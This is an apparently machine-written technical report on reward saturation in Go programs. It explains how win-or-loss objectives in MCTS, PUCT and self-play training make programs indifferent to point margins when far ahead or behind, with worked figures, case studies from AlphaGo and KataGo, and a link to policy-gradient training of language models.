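# Reward saturation in game search and reinforcement learning: when an objective stops telling good moves from better ones

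## Games, search and the objectives that programs maximise

A program playing the board game Go might be ten points ahead with a few moves left, and have a choice between a move that keeps the whole lead and one that gives away a point. If the program chooses moves only by their chance of winning, the two are equal, because both win, and it may well play the one that loses a point.

This is an example of reward saturation. An objective, the number a program tries to maximise, flattens near its upper or lower limit, so real differences in outcome barely change its value. The wasted point does no harm in this game, but the flattening matters more when the lead is less safe than the program estimates. It also occurs in training language models, where an answer is often graded only as right or wrong.

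### How Go is scored

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones and removes it from the board by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. If both pass, the player with the higher score wins.

Most Go programs use a variant of the Chinese rules, under which a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point those stones enclose. In their 2013 survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud score a finished game on a 7×7 board, in which Black has 21 points, White has 28 plus a bonus of 5.5, and White wins by 12.5. Japanese and Korean rules count territory instead of area, so captured stones earn points and stones on the board do not (British Go Association, *Comparison of Some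 Go Rules*). The choice makes little difference here because the two counts agree in normal play, as the American Go Association (1991) shows in explaining its own rules.

White receives bonus points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced the program KataGo, gives 7.5 points as the typical komi. The half point rules out ties and lets very small differences settle a game. On a full board of 361 points, Black loses by half a point with 184 points to White's 177, but wins by a point and a half with 185 to 176.

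In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and each win added one to the match score regardless of the margin. Silver, Huang and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation.

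When the players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and place handicap stones, usually two to nine, before White's first move. Komi then normally drops to half a point, but Silver and colleagues left it at 7.5 in AlphaGo's handicap games because they had trained the program's evaluation specifically for that komi. A program giving a large handicap starts well behind, so its estimated chance of winning can be close to zero from the first move. Some programs have used dynamic komi to deal with this, changing the komi only in their own calculations. AlphaGo did not use it.

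### Monte Carlo tree search with simulated games

Chess programs traditionally looked some moves ahead and then applied a formula to the resulting position. In Go this worked badly, mainly because nobody had a formula that was both fast and reasonably accurate. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, gets round the problem by playing games out to the end, where the rules alone determine who has won. Each such trial is a playout. The program builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves, and it repeats four steps until its time runs out:

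1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows branches down the tree, at each node taking the move with the highest selection score.
2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position as a new node.
3. **Evaluate.** From the new node it plays a quick game to the end, choosing moves for both sides at random or by simple rules, and counts the board.
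4. **Back up.** It passes the result back along the path it took, updating the number of playouts and the share of wins at every node on the way.

The selection score has to balance two needs: more information about moves that look good, and some information about moves that the program has hardly tried. In the classical version that Couëtoux and colleagues give, it is

selection score = win rate of the move + √(log n / m)

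where n is the number of playouts that have passed through the position and m the number that went on to this move. With n at 1,000, a move tried 10 times gets a bonus of about 0.83, and a move tried 500 times gets about 0.12. A neglected move therefore gets another trial soon, and if it keeps losing, its low win rate drags the score down again. Playouts pile up on the better moves. At the end the program usually plays the move with the most playouts, which Silver and colleagues found less sensitive to outliers than the move with the highest average.

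After counting the board, the program has the exact margin, but in the fourth step it sends only a win or a loss back up the tree, typically as 1 for a win and 0 or −1 for a loss. Human players routinely think in points. One Go proverb advises playing elsewhere if a move is worth only 15 points. In discussing it, Couëtoux and colleagues remark that "the concept of points is not included in MCTS."

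Both sides also blunder constantly in the simulated games, so a win rate from playouts measures how often a side wins when two weak players take over from the new node. Better rules for choosing the simulated moves help, but they make the playouts slower.

### Value networks and self-play

AlphaGo supplemented the simulated games with a value network, a neural network trained to take a board position and predict the result as a single number. Its predictions came close to the accuracy of simulated games played with much stronger moves, using 15,000 times less computation. The program evaluated each new position with both the network and a quick simulated game, then averaged the two results. A second network, the policy network, took a position and gave a probability for each legal move, which the search used to choose which moves to explore first.

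*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, which no longer uses simulated games. It relies instead on the quality of its network, according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). A single network outputs both the move probabilities and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). A value of v corresponds to a win probability of (v + 1)/2, so 0 is an even game and −0.8 is a 10% chance of winning, the level at which the original AlphaGo resigned.

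The four steps stay in the same order. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the node, runs the network once, stores the move probabilities on the new branches and backs up the network's value estimate, v. A playout now means a descent of the tree that ends with a network evaluation, without playing the game to its end.

Selection now follows a rule called PUCT. In Wu's version for KataGo, the search goes to the child node c with the highest value of

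PUCT(c) = V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average of all the evaluations below c, from the point of view of the player choosing. P(c), often called the prior, is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone to c, and N is the total over all the children. The constant k sets how much the search explores, and is 1.1 in KataGo.

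The second term, a bonus, shrinks as a move receives playouts and grows slowly as the other moves receive them. After 100 playouts through a position, a move with a prior of 0.4 and 60 playouts has a bonus of about 0.07, while a move with a prior of 0.1 and 5 playouts has a bonus of about 0.18. The search chooses the second move over the first for the next playout only if the second's average value is less than 0.11 lower. With many playouts the bonuses fade and the choice depends on V, so the search can separate two moves only as far as their values differ.

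AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights and learned from self-play. The program played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days, running 1,600 playouts for every move. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the proportions in which the search had distributed its playouts, since the search usually picks stronger moves than the network does alone. It also moved v towards z, the actual result of the game, by reducing the squared error (z − v)². The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better games to train on. After those three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

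The result z is either +1 or −1. Silver and colleagues show a self-play game from hour 70 that White won by half a point, and a win like that gets the same label as a rout. Wu points out that this gives the network little to learn from, "only one noisy binary result per entire game." He also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, and in his comparison runs this made learning more efficient.

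### Two objectives

The final score margin, m, is the player's points minus the opponent's, with komi included. The result, z, is +1 when m is above zero and −1 when it is below. A program can try to maximise the average of either z or m over the ways the game might go.

The first objective is the expected win or loss, the average of z. If the win probability is p, this average is 2p − 1, so maximising it is the same as maximising the chance of winning. The second is the expected score margin, the average of m. The two averages can even have opposite signs, so that a player is ahead by one and behind by the other. Suppose four playouts for Black end in wins by 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 points and a loss by 20.5. Black wins three of the four, so the average of z is 0.5, but the average margin is −2.5.

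Utility means whatever number the search maximises, which can be either of these or a mixture of the two. Wu therefore defines V(c) in the PUCT rule as average predicted utility. A programmer can change the utility without changing the select, expand, evaluate and back-up steps, though k may need adjusting if the new values are on a different scale.

The expected-margin objective values every point equally, so its graph against the final margin is a straight line. The win-or-loss objective is a step at zero, flat on both sides. During play the final margin is unknown, so the program can only estimate its chance of winning. That estimate approaches 1 or 0 gradually as the game becomes one-sided, and the flattening near those two values is called saturation.

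A slack move gives up points without changing who is expected to win. The second move in the opening example is slack because it lowers the expected margin by exactly one point but, provided the win is certain, doesn't change the result. A losing player can make slack moves too, since a loss by thirty is no worse than a loss by twenty when only the result counts.

### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

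So far the objective has mostly guided a search. It can also be used to train a network directly, an approach later applied to language models. The original AlphaGo used this approach in one stage of its training, where the method is easiest to see.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. A reward is the number used in training to score what the policy did. AlphaGo's reward was zero at every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

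A policy-gradient update makes actions that led to good rewards more probable and actions that led to bad ones less so. The program plays a complete game, sampling its moves from the policy. Training then goes back through the game, and for each move a in position s it changes the network's weights in proportion to

(z − b) × gradient of log p(a | s)

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to change the weights so that the move becomes more probable. The factor in front sets the size of the change, and its sign determines whether the move becomes more or less probable. With b at zero, the update makes every move in a won game slightly more probable, including the mistakes, and every move in a lost game slightly less probable. This crude way of assigning credit works only because the errors average out over many games. Silver and colleagues ran 10,000 batches of 128 games each.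 The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from, and 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without using any search.

The baseline b estimates the result expected from that position. Subtracting it from the actual result z gives the advantage, z − b, and makes the updates less noisy. In AlphaGo's second round of training, using the value network as the baseline brought a small gain in strength. In an even position the baseline is 0, so a win gives an advantage of +1. In a position with a 98% chance of winning the baseline is 0.96, so a win gives only +0.04, while a loss gives −1.96. If the policy wins every time and the baseline is accurate, the advantage is zero and the weights do not change.

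AlphaGo Zero dropped policy gradients and trained its policy on the search's choices. Policy gradients are widely used to train language models, though, and the terms carry over almost unchanged. The policy is the language model, the situation is the question together with the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A rollout is one complete answer. (Go programmers have long used "rollout" for a simulated game, which this report calls a playout.) The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete, just as AlphaGo's arrived only at the end of the game.

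## Why a nearly decided position hides the difference between moves

### From points to win probability

A ten-point lead is worth more with five moves left than with the whole board still to play. To turn a lead into a chance of winning, a program therefore needs two numbers. One is the expected margin, written m from here on. The other is a steepness, b, which rises as the final score becomes more predictable. A simple curve that uses both is the sigmoid:

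p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·m))

In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) built a Go program around this curve. Its network estimates the margin and the steepness for every position.

The slope of the curve gives the value of a point in win probability. Differentiating p with respect to m gives

dp/dm = b · exp(−b·m) / (1 + exp(−b·m))²

and since 1 − p equals exp(−b·m) / (1 + exp(−b·m)), this simplifies to

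dp/dm = b · p · (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 in an even game, its highest value, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

With b = 0.5, giving away one point in an even game lowers the win probability from 50% to 37.8%, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. With a ten-point lead, it lowers the win probability from 99.33% to 98.90%, a drop of 0.43 percentage points, which is about a twenty-eighth as large. Because the curve is symmetrical, the effect is similarly small for a player who is ten points behind, who loses only about 0.26 percentage points by giving away one more point.

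The steepness b matters as much as the lead. If b were 0.1, as it might be early in a game, a ten-point lead would give a win probability of only 73%, and gaining or losing a point would still change that by about two percentage points. The curve is much steeper near the end. In an earlier test on a 7×7 board, Morandin and colleagues' networks estimated b at above 5 in finished and nearly finished positions. At b = 5, a move that cuts the lead from 2.5 points to 1.5 lowers the win probability by only about 0.05 percentage points, so late in the game even a small lead saturates it.

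The sigmoid model fits badly when a game depends on whether one large group of stones lives. If Black wins by 30 points when the group lives and loses by 30 when it dies, its win probability may well be 50%, yet gaining one point elsewhere doesn't change who wins. The model can represent this only with a very low b. Ignoring the extra point does no harm here, though, because the group decides the game.

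### Why the playouts needed go up

A program could still tell two moves apart by a small difference if it could measure that difference precisely. In the older programs, which play simulated games to the end, each playout is a win with probability p and otherwise a loss. After n playouts, the measured win rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This noise also shrinks as the game becomes one-sided, since nearly all playouts then end the same way.

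To compare two moves with true win probabilities p₁ and p₂, the program needs the gap between them to stand out from the noise in both measurements. A common standard, 95% confidence, asks for a gap of 1.96 standard deviations. With n playouts on each move, this means

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the even game, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.3775. The sum in the brackets is 0.250 + 0.235 = 0.485, and the squared gap is 0.0150, so n = 3.84 × 0.485 / 0.0150, or about 124. With the ten-point lead, the sum falls to 0.00665 + 0.01087 = 0.0175 and the squared gap to 0.0000184, so n is about 3,650.

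| Expected margin | Win probability | Cost of giving away a point (percentage points) | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.2 | 124 |
| 5 | 92.4% | 4.3 | 360 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.43 | 3,650 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.003 | 530,000 |

Between the first row and the third, the noise falls by a factor of about 5 and the gap by a factor of about 28. The general rule follows from the slope. Two moves that differ by a small number of points, d, differ in win probability by about b·d·p(1 − p), while the noise in the comparison is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting the gap to 1.96 times the noise gives

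n ≈ 2 × 1.96² / (b² · d² · p(1 − p))

The number of playouts needed therefore grows as 1/(p(1 − p)). This rule is only approximate here because a whole point is not a very small step on the curve. With p halfway between the two moves, it gives 125 and 3,600 playouts.

Allocating the playouts more cleverly would not remove this growth. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) surveys the limits on how quickly any procedure can find the best of several options by sampling. For win-or-loss results, the information one sample gives about which of two options is better is less than the squared gap divided by p(1 − p). The gap is itself proportional to p(1 − p), so this upper bound on the information per playout is also proportional to p(1 − p).

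Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, blamed a "low signal-to-noise ratio" for the poor moves that programs like his own, Pachi, made in very one-sided positions. When a program is far ahead, he explained, so many simulated games end in a win anyway that a useful move scores only slightly better than one that does almost nothing. He tried to make the difference clearer with dynamic komi, which makes the game look close again.

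### What the search does when the values are flat

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo average a network's estimates instead of counting wins and losses, which removes much of the noise from simulated games. However, when the moves in a position have nearly equal estimates, their selection rule, PUCT, favours the moves to which the network gave the highest probabilities before the search began.

If every move has the same average value V, PUCT chooses between them by its bonus alone. The next playout goes to the move with the highest P / (1 + N(c)), where P is the move's prior and N(c) is its number of playouts so far. This evens out the ratio across moves, so each move's number of playouts ends up roughly proportional to its prior. Wu points this out in a footnote and adds that, in informal tests, the property seemed important for the prior to converge during training. This is likely because a search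 that finds no difference between the moves then returns the network's own probabilities, so the training target doesn't push the network to change them.

The classical selection rule has no prior, so when win rates are equal it spreads the playouts evenly, and chance differences in the simulated games determine which move ranks first.

When the values differ, the playouts settle between the prior and the values. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that each move's share of the playouts is approximately

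share = (k / √N) · P / (u − V)

where u is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. In effect, the search maximises average value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a simple derivation: a long search drives the selection scores of all the moves towards a common value, and that value is u. PUCT's inventors did not design it this way. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) treats the penalty as a justification found in hindsight for a rule of thumb.

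The weight of the prior, k/√N, shrinks slowly as N grows, so the search may need to run for a very long time before a small difference in value outweighs the prior. Suppose a program that maximises only its chance of winning has two moves. One keeps the whole lead and has a prior of 0.2; the other gives away a point and has a prior of 0.8. Suppose also that k is 1.1, as in KataGo, and that the program has the exact value of both moves. Values run from −1 to +1, so the gap in V is twice the gap in win probability. The gap in V is 0.245 in the even game and 0.0086 with the ten-point lead.

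After 1,600 playouts, the number AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training, the better move has 91% of the playouts in the even game. With the ten-point lead it has only 26%, barely more than its prior, and the program loses the point. The two moves have equal numbers of playouts when the gap in V equals 2k(0.8 − 0.2)/√N. This happens after fewer than 30 playouts in the even game but about 23,600 with the lead.

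These numbers grow as the square of 1/(p(1 − p)), faster than those for simulated games, because PUCT's bonus does not shrink when the game becomes one-sided. The program's play may not look random, since the prior reflects what the network has learned from other positions. But in a flat position, the search does little to correct a prior that favors worse moves.

### Errors that more playouts do not remove

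So far the estimates have had random errors at worst, but real evaluations also have systematic errors, which extra playouts don't remove. Suppose the evaluation overrates the slack move by half a percentage point. This hardly matters in the even game, where the better move is ahead by 12.2 percentage points. With a ten-point lead, the better move is ahead by only 0.43 percentage points, so the error reverses the order, and extra playouts make the program more likely to choose the slack move.

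Training does little to remove such small errors. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's network gives two positions whose leads differ by one point the same value, halfway between their correct values. In an even game, this adds about 0.015 to the squared error that training is meant to reduce. With a ten-point lead, it adds only about 0.00002, roughly 800 times less. KataGo's logarithmic loss for the game result penalises the confusion more evenly, but the penalty is still about 30 times smaller with a ten-point lead than in an even game.

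Search can correct an evaluation only if it reaches positions where the evaluation is right. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested the leading programs of 2012–13 on positions that simulated games tend to misplay. One set contained 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones without losing its own. Raising the number of simulated games from 1,000 to 128,000 generally helped only slightly. Fuego, whose simulated games used no knowledge of seki, failed about half the positions. Aya was an exception, improving from 27 correct answers to 32.

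In another set of 15 positions, White was winning with two groups that a competent player could easily keep alive. White often lost one of them in the simulated games. As Huang and Müller note, if the simulations get each group right 60% of the time, they get both right only 36% of the time. Black's true chance of winning was zero in every position, but Fuego's estimate stayed above 30% even with 128,000 playouts.

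Huang and Müller chose these positions to be hard, and the errors were large. In a saturated position, a far smaller error is enough to change which move the program chooses. When the program is losing, the search may even favor moves with such errors. Baudiš observed that the move with the highest measured win rate then tends to be the one that the random simulations evaluate least accurately.

Deeper search can also make decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews earlier work in which Nau and colleagues found this effect most pronounced in games with many possible moves, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation that takes few distinct values. A saturated evaluation comes close to meeting the last condition, but the link to slack moves is only suggestive because Nau and colleagues did not find the effect widespread in real games.

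### When a flat estimate can lose the game

Two moves can look equally good because they are equal, because the difference between them is too small to measure, or because the estimate is wrong. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the program's numbers alone, but their risks are very different.

When every available move really does win, a slack move only loses points. But a slower win gives the program more chances to make a real mistake later and lose the game. This matters more in chess, where a player can keep a winning position for a long time without finishing the game. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes a chess program, SOLIS, for which a forced mate in one move and a forced mate in twenty both have a win probability of 1.0. SOLIS sometimes chooses the longer line, which gives the opponent room to complicate the position and occasionally leads to a draw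 or a loss.

**The difference is real but too small to measure.** Giving away one point with a ten-point lead, at b = 0.5, causes about one extra loss in 230 games. A program that did this repeatedly would eventually lose its lead, but each point given away reduces the win probability more as the lead shrinks. The win probability falls by 7 percentage points as the lead drops from ten points to five, and by 42 as it drops from five to zero. The number of playouts needed to distinguish the moves also falls, from 3,650 at a ten-point lead to about 360 at a five-point lead. If the estimates are accurate, the search can start preferring the better move while the program is still well ahead, so this kind of saturation can lose a game, but not often.

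**The estimate is wrongly near 0 or 1.** This is the most dangerous case, because the correction that protects an accurate program may come too late. Suppose the program estimates that it is ten points ahead when the game is even. By its estimate, giving away a point lowers its win probability by 0.43 percentage points, but the true drop is 12.2 percentage points. Spending a move to make a weak group safe also barely raises its estimated win probability, which is already close to 1.

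In an extreme example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. This opponent, which loses to human amateurs, lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the group.

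KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues consider it much stronger than the best human players. The opponent won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 when it searched ten million. With so few games, the last two figures could differ by chance, but both are clearly below the first.

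This error came from KataGo's misjudgement of the group, not from saturation. A program maximising its margin from the same misjudgement would probably have lost the group too. Saturation adds to the problem because, while the estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, it gives almost no reason to prefer a safer move. Correcting the evaluation is the more direct repair. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind, and the original opponent's win rate fell sharply. After further training, however, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against one of the retrained networks, again with 4,096 positions per move.

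A program that resigns when its estimated chance of winning is low, as AlphaGo did below 10%, can give up a game it might have won if that estimate is badly wrong. Wu had both sides play KataGo's training games to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns, he reduced the search and kept fewer of the positions for training, down to one in ten as the estimate approached zero.

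## Careless play when ahead and reckless play when behind

### Points lost in won endgames

In May 2017 AlphaGo played three games in Wuzhen, China, against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. It won the first by half a point, though the game was less close than that margin suggests. According to the American Go E-Journal, the professional player Michael Redmond judged that AlphaGo was leading from fairly early on. Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, wrote that AlphaGo "let Ke Jie get to a 0.5 point margin."

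Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 as examples of AlphaGo's suboptimal endgame play. Their source is *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo's games, and the page they cite is in the chapter on this first game. Ke Jie opened with a black stone (Hassabis and Silver, *AlphaGo's next move*, 2017), so the even-numbered moves are AlphaGo's. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, attributed the narrow result to the objective. He told the press conference that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

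Redmond saw the same thing in the 60 games that a version of AlphaGo called Master played against top human players early in 2017. In the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), he praised how Master simplified complicated middle games but noted its "disturbing habit" of giving away several points late in the game and winning by as little as possible.

He made that remark while introducing a series on 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, and said the program had changed dramatically since Master. His comments on the self-play games are mixed. The American Go E-Journal reported that he called the endgame of game 5 "beautiful". The journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) says game 44 finished with "a half point difference of course". A half-point result between two equal players is weak evidence of slack play, because the game may have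 been close throughout.

These are expert opinions on individual games. In July 2019, Morandin and colleagues ran a blind comparison on the 9×9 board. DeepMind had not released AlphaGo, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. Leela Zero won all 200 games it played as White against a weaker version of SAI. SAI's strongest network, set to aim for high scores, won 194 of 200 against the same opponent.

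The researchers drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and hid which program had played. Two strong amateurs then independently estimated the scores and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner. They found no such moves in 18 of SAI's 20 wins, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3.

If the sample is typical, Leela Zero gave away points in about 90 of its 200 games and still lost none of them. It was also the stronger program, beating the same high-scoring version of SAI in 359 of 400 games. Slack moves therefore don't mean that a player is weak, at least on a small board.

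### Failed threats in a lost position

AlphaGo's best-known bad moves came in March 2016, in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, after it had won the first three. Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's account that the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

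The mistake at move 79 was a misjudgement, not a case of saturation, since the curve is still steep at a 70% win probability. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond became convinced after reviewing the game that move 78 should not have worked. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the error the next day.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, identifies AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161 as threats that the opponent could easily refute. Such a move either loses points or uses up a chance that might have been valuable later. Kierulf attributes these moves to the way MCTS averages its results. The search finds the correct answer to the threat, but it also runs some playouts in which the opponent ignores it. The threat succeeds in those playouts, which raises the move's average.

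This effect gets stronger as the position gets worse. Take the sigmoid model with b = 0.5, and suppose that a threat costs one point if the opponent answers it and gains twenty if the opponent doesn't. The threat looks better than a quiet move, one that leaves the expected margin unchanged, once a certain share of its playouts ignore it:

| Position before the threat | Win probability | Cost if answered (percentage points) | Share of playouts that must ignore the threat |
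|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 12.2 | 1 in 5 |
| 4.4 points behind | 10% | 3.7 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 points behind | 0.67% | 0.26 | 1 in 380 |

In an even game, the search would have to misjudge the opponent's reply badly to choose a reckless threat, but at ten points behind, a few stray playouts are enough. If the opponent has one correct answer and one reply that ignores the threat, the classical selection rule still gives the bad reply about 6 of the first 1,000 playouts, more than twice the share needed to cause the error. More search fixes this, because the share falls as playouts accumulate. With a hundred replies that ignore the threat, however, the fix would take about half a million playouts on that one move.

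AlphaGo's policy network directs the search towards sensible replies, so these last figures overstate the problem for AlphaGo. The extreme bottom row may not apply either. If AlphaGo still resigned below 10% in the Lee match, its estimated chance of winning at move 161 was probably above 10%, where the curve has flattened only moderately. Averaging would then explain more of the bad play than saturation does. Kierulf's diagnosis is plausible but untested, because he did not have AlphaGo's search records.

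He argues that whether an opponent answers an obvious threat is a yes-or-no matter. His preferred fix is therefore for the search to assume the opponent's best reply to such a threat instead of averaging over all replies.

A win-only objective justifies some desperate moves. If quiet play is certain to lose, a risky invasion with a 2% chance of success is correct, even if it usually turns a ten-point loss into a forty-point one. A threat that any competent opponent will answer is not justified, because it doesn't improve the real chance of winning.

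### Handicap games before neural networks

The older programs had met both problems in handicap games, where one side starts far ahead. A program given many handicap stones against a professional could win almost every simulated game before it had made a move. According to Baudiš, the program then tended to play moves that did little to secure its stones or territory, and it carelessly entered sequences where a mistake was likely. A strong human with the same lead would first strengthen the position, close off the remaining openings for attack and avoid unclear fights.

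When a program gave a large handicap, it lost nearly all of its simulated games at the start. Strong human players in this position tend to play patiently and catch up gradually as the weaker player makes mistakes. The program often played a move that its opponent would refute but its own simulations did not, rather than setting a sophisticated trap.

Baudiš measured the effect by having his program Pachi play fast games against GNU Go, an older, classical program. When Pachi took Black with handicap stones against GNU Go's level 10, it did worse than GNU Go's much weaker level 1 did with the same stones. The comparison is rough because, as he warns, two versions of one program may play each other in unrepresentative ways. Changing only Pachi gave firmer evidence. Its handicap results clearly improved when dynamic komi made the game look closer, so the lopsided start had been making it lose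 games it could have won.

Programs did not always drift when they had a large lead. In 2011, at a competition in Paris, Pachi took a seven-stone handicap against Zhou Junxun, a 9-dan professional, and won when he resigned after 120 moves. A complicated fight in which Pachi killed an invading group decided the game, and Zhou commented that Pachi had played this part at a professional level. The fight may have helped, because a fight over a large group puts the result in doubt, so better moves win noticeably more simulations than worse ones. However, this is only one game, and Pachi was running on a cluster of machines.

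The problem persisted in programs that use neural networks. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) lists suboptimal moves when ahead and poor handicap play among the consequences of the win-or-loss reward in programs like AlphaGo.

### Whether a slack move is a mistake

Go players began arguing about this as soon as the Lee Sedol match ended. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, yamiyodare (2016) suggested training extra value networks with different komi so that AlphaGo could choose the largest of several apparently certain wins. DrStraw asked why it should need to win by more. Kirby argued that giving up a few points is sensible if it leads to a simpler position, with less chance of a surprise like Lee's move 78. Dave Sigaty added that professionals also reduce uncertainty when they judge that they are ahead.

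Giving up points when ahead is sometimes right. In the sigmoid model, simplifying the position raises the steepness b. Suppose a player with a ten-point lead at b = 0.5 gives up one point, and this settles enough of the board to raise b to 0.6. The win probability rises from 99.33% to 99.55%. If b stays at 0.5, it drops to 98.90%. The player breaks even when b rises to about 0.56.

This only describes moves that a program maximising its win probability has good reason to choose, not points lost for nothing. Late in the endgame most of the board is settled, so there is usually little uncertainty left to remove. Bill Spight, the main critic in yamiyodare's thread, thought that many of the programs' moves when ahead looked silly rather than safe. Redmond's description of Master is consistent with both kinds of move, since Master simplified the middle game, which may well have lowered its risk,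 and then lost points in the endgame.

Spight's main objection was that a later error might be larger than the remaining lead. Another player, mitsun, replied that the program's estimate already includes this risk. Spight answered that the estimate itself has an error. The accuracy of the estimate matters because losing a point makes almost no difference if the estimate is accurate, but uses up a safety margin that the program needs if the estimate is too high. Robert Jasiek similarly argued that a program that always played the endgame perfectly would not need to maximise its score, but that AlphaGo's endgame was not perfect.

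Spight also suggested testing AlphaGo on positions from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Its endgame problems split into independent parts, so perfect play can be calculated. Eight years later, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reported a test of this kind on KataGo. KataGo played White against an exact solver from 120 positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. Searching 100 nodes per move, KataGo lost 11 games. The solver won all 120 when it played White from the same positions.

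Much larger searches helped only a little, and not consistently. In one position, only one move wins. KataGo's policy network gave it a probability of 10%, against 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. Even with 200,000 nodes, the search never chose the winning move and kept switching between the losing ones. Its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 30–34%, although the true figure was 100%.

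This is good evidence that half a point is not a safe lead, even for a program far stronger than any human. It is weaker evidence about how often slack moves lose games. The researchers chose these puzzles because perfect play is known, and many come from the same few games. KataGo had not lost a larger lead to reach these positions, and in the last example it underestimated its chances. Still, a program that enters such an endgame two or three points ahead can win despite an error that would have lost the game if it had led by only half a point.

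Direct examples of a slack move losing a game are harder to find. Spight thought that AlphaGo's move 262 in the final game against Lee Sedol might have lost a point, but AlphaGo still won. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* records that the game stayed close until the end and that Lee resigned after 280 moves.

In a game against AlphaGo Zero, Master may have played safe because of a wrong estimate. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond had the impression that Master was "closing up shop", as it had when winning against human players, and wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence. He offered this as a guess. At least one programmer of the older simulation-based programs has reported that versions scored only on winning or losing give away points and sometimes lose unnecessarily as a result. That report is also anecdotal and gives no count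 of games.

Leela Zero's 200 wins suggest the opposite, but its opponent was much weaker and may have been unable to punish mistakes. Its record against SAI doesn't settle the question either, because the two programs had different networks as well as different objectives. A controlled test would change only how one program treats the margin and measure its wins against strong opponents. The evidence from actual games supports Spight's claim that a lost point can matter, but it probably rarely does when the program is much stronger than its opponent.

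### What the slack moves cost a learner

A slack move can mislead people who study it, even if it never loses a game. In his second post, yamiyodare said he wanted AlphaGo to win by more so that it would show its best endgame moves and players could compare them with those of professionals. A program whose objective ignores the margin doesn't reliably play its best endgame moves. In the Ke Jie game, for example, AlphaGo's moves 210 and 214 were mistakes that someone studying the game might copy.

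The same move also lowers the learner's chance of winning more than it lowers the program's. Weaker players make larger errors later in the game, so their final score is less predictable and their win-probability curve is less steep. With a ten-point lead, losing a point reduces win probability nearly five times as much at b = 0.1 as at b = 0.5.

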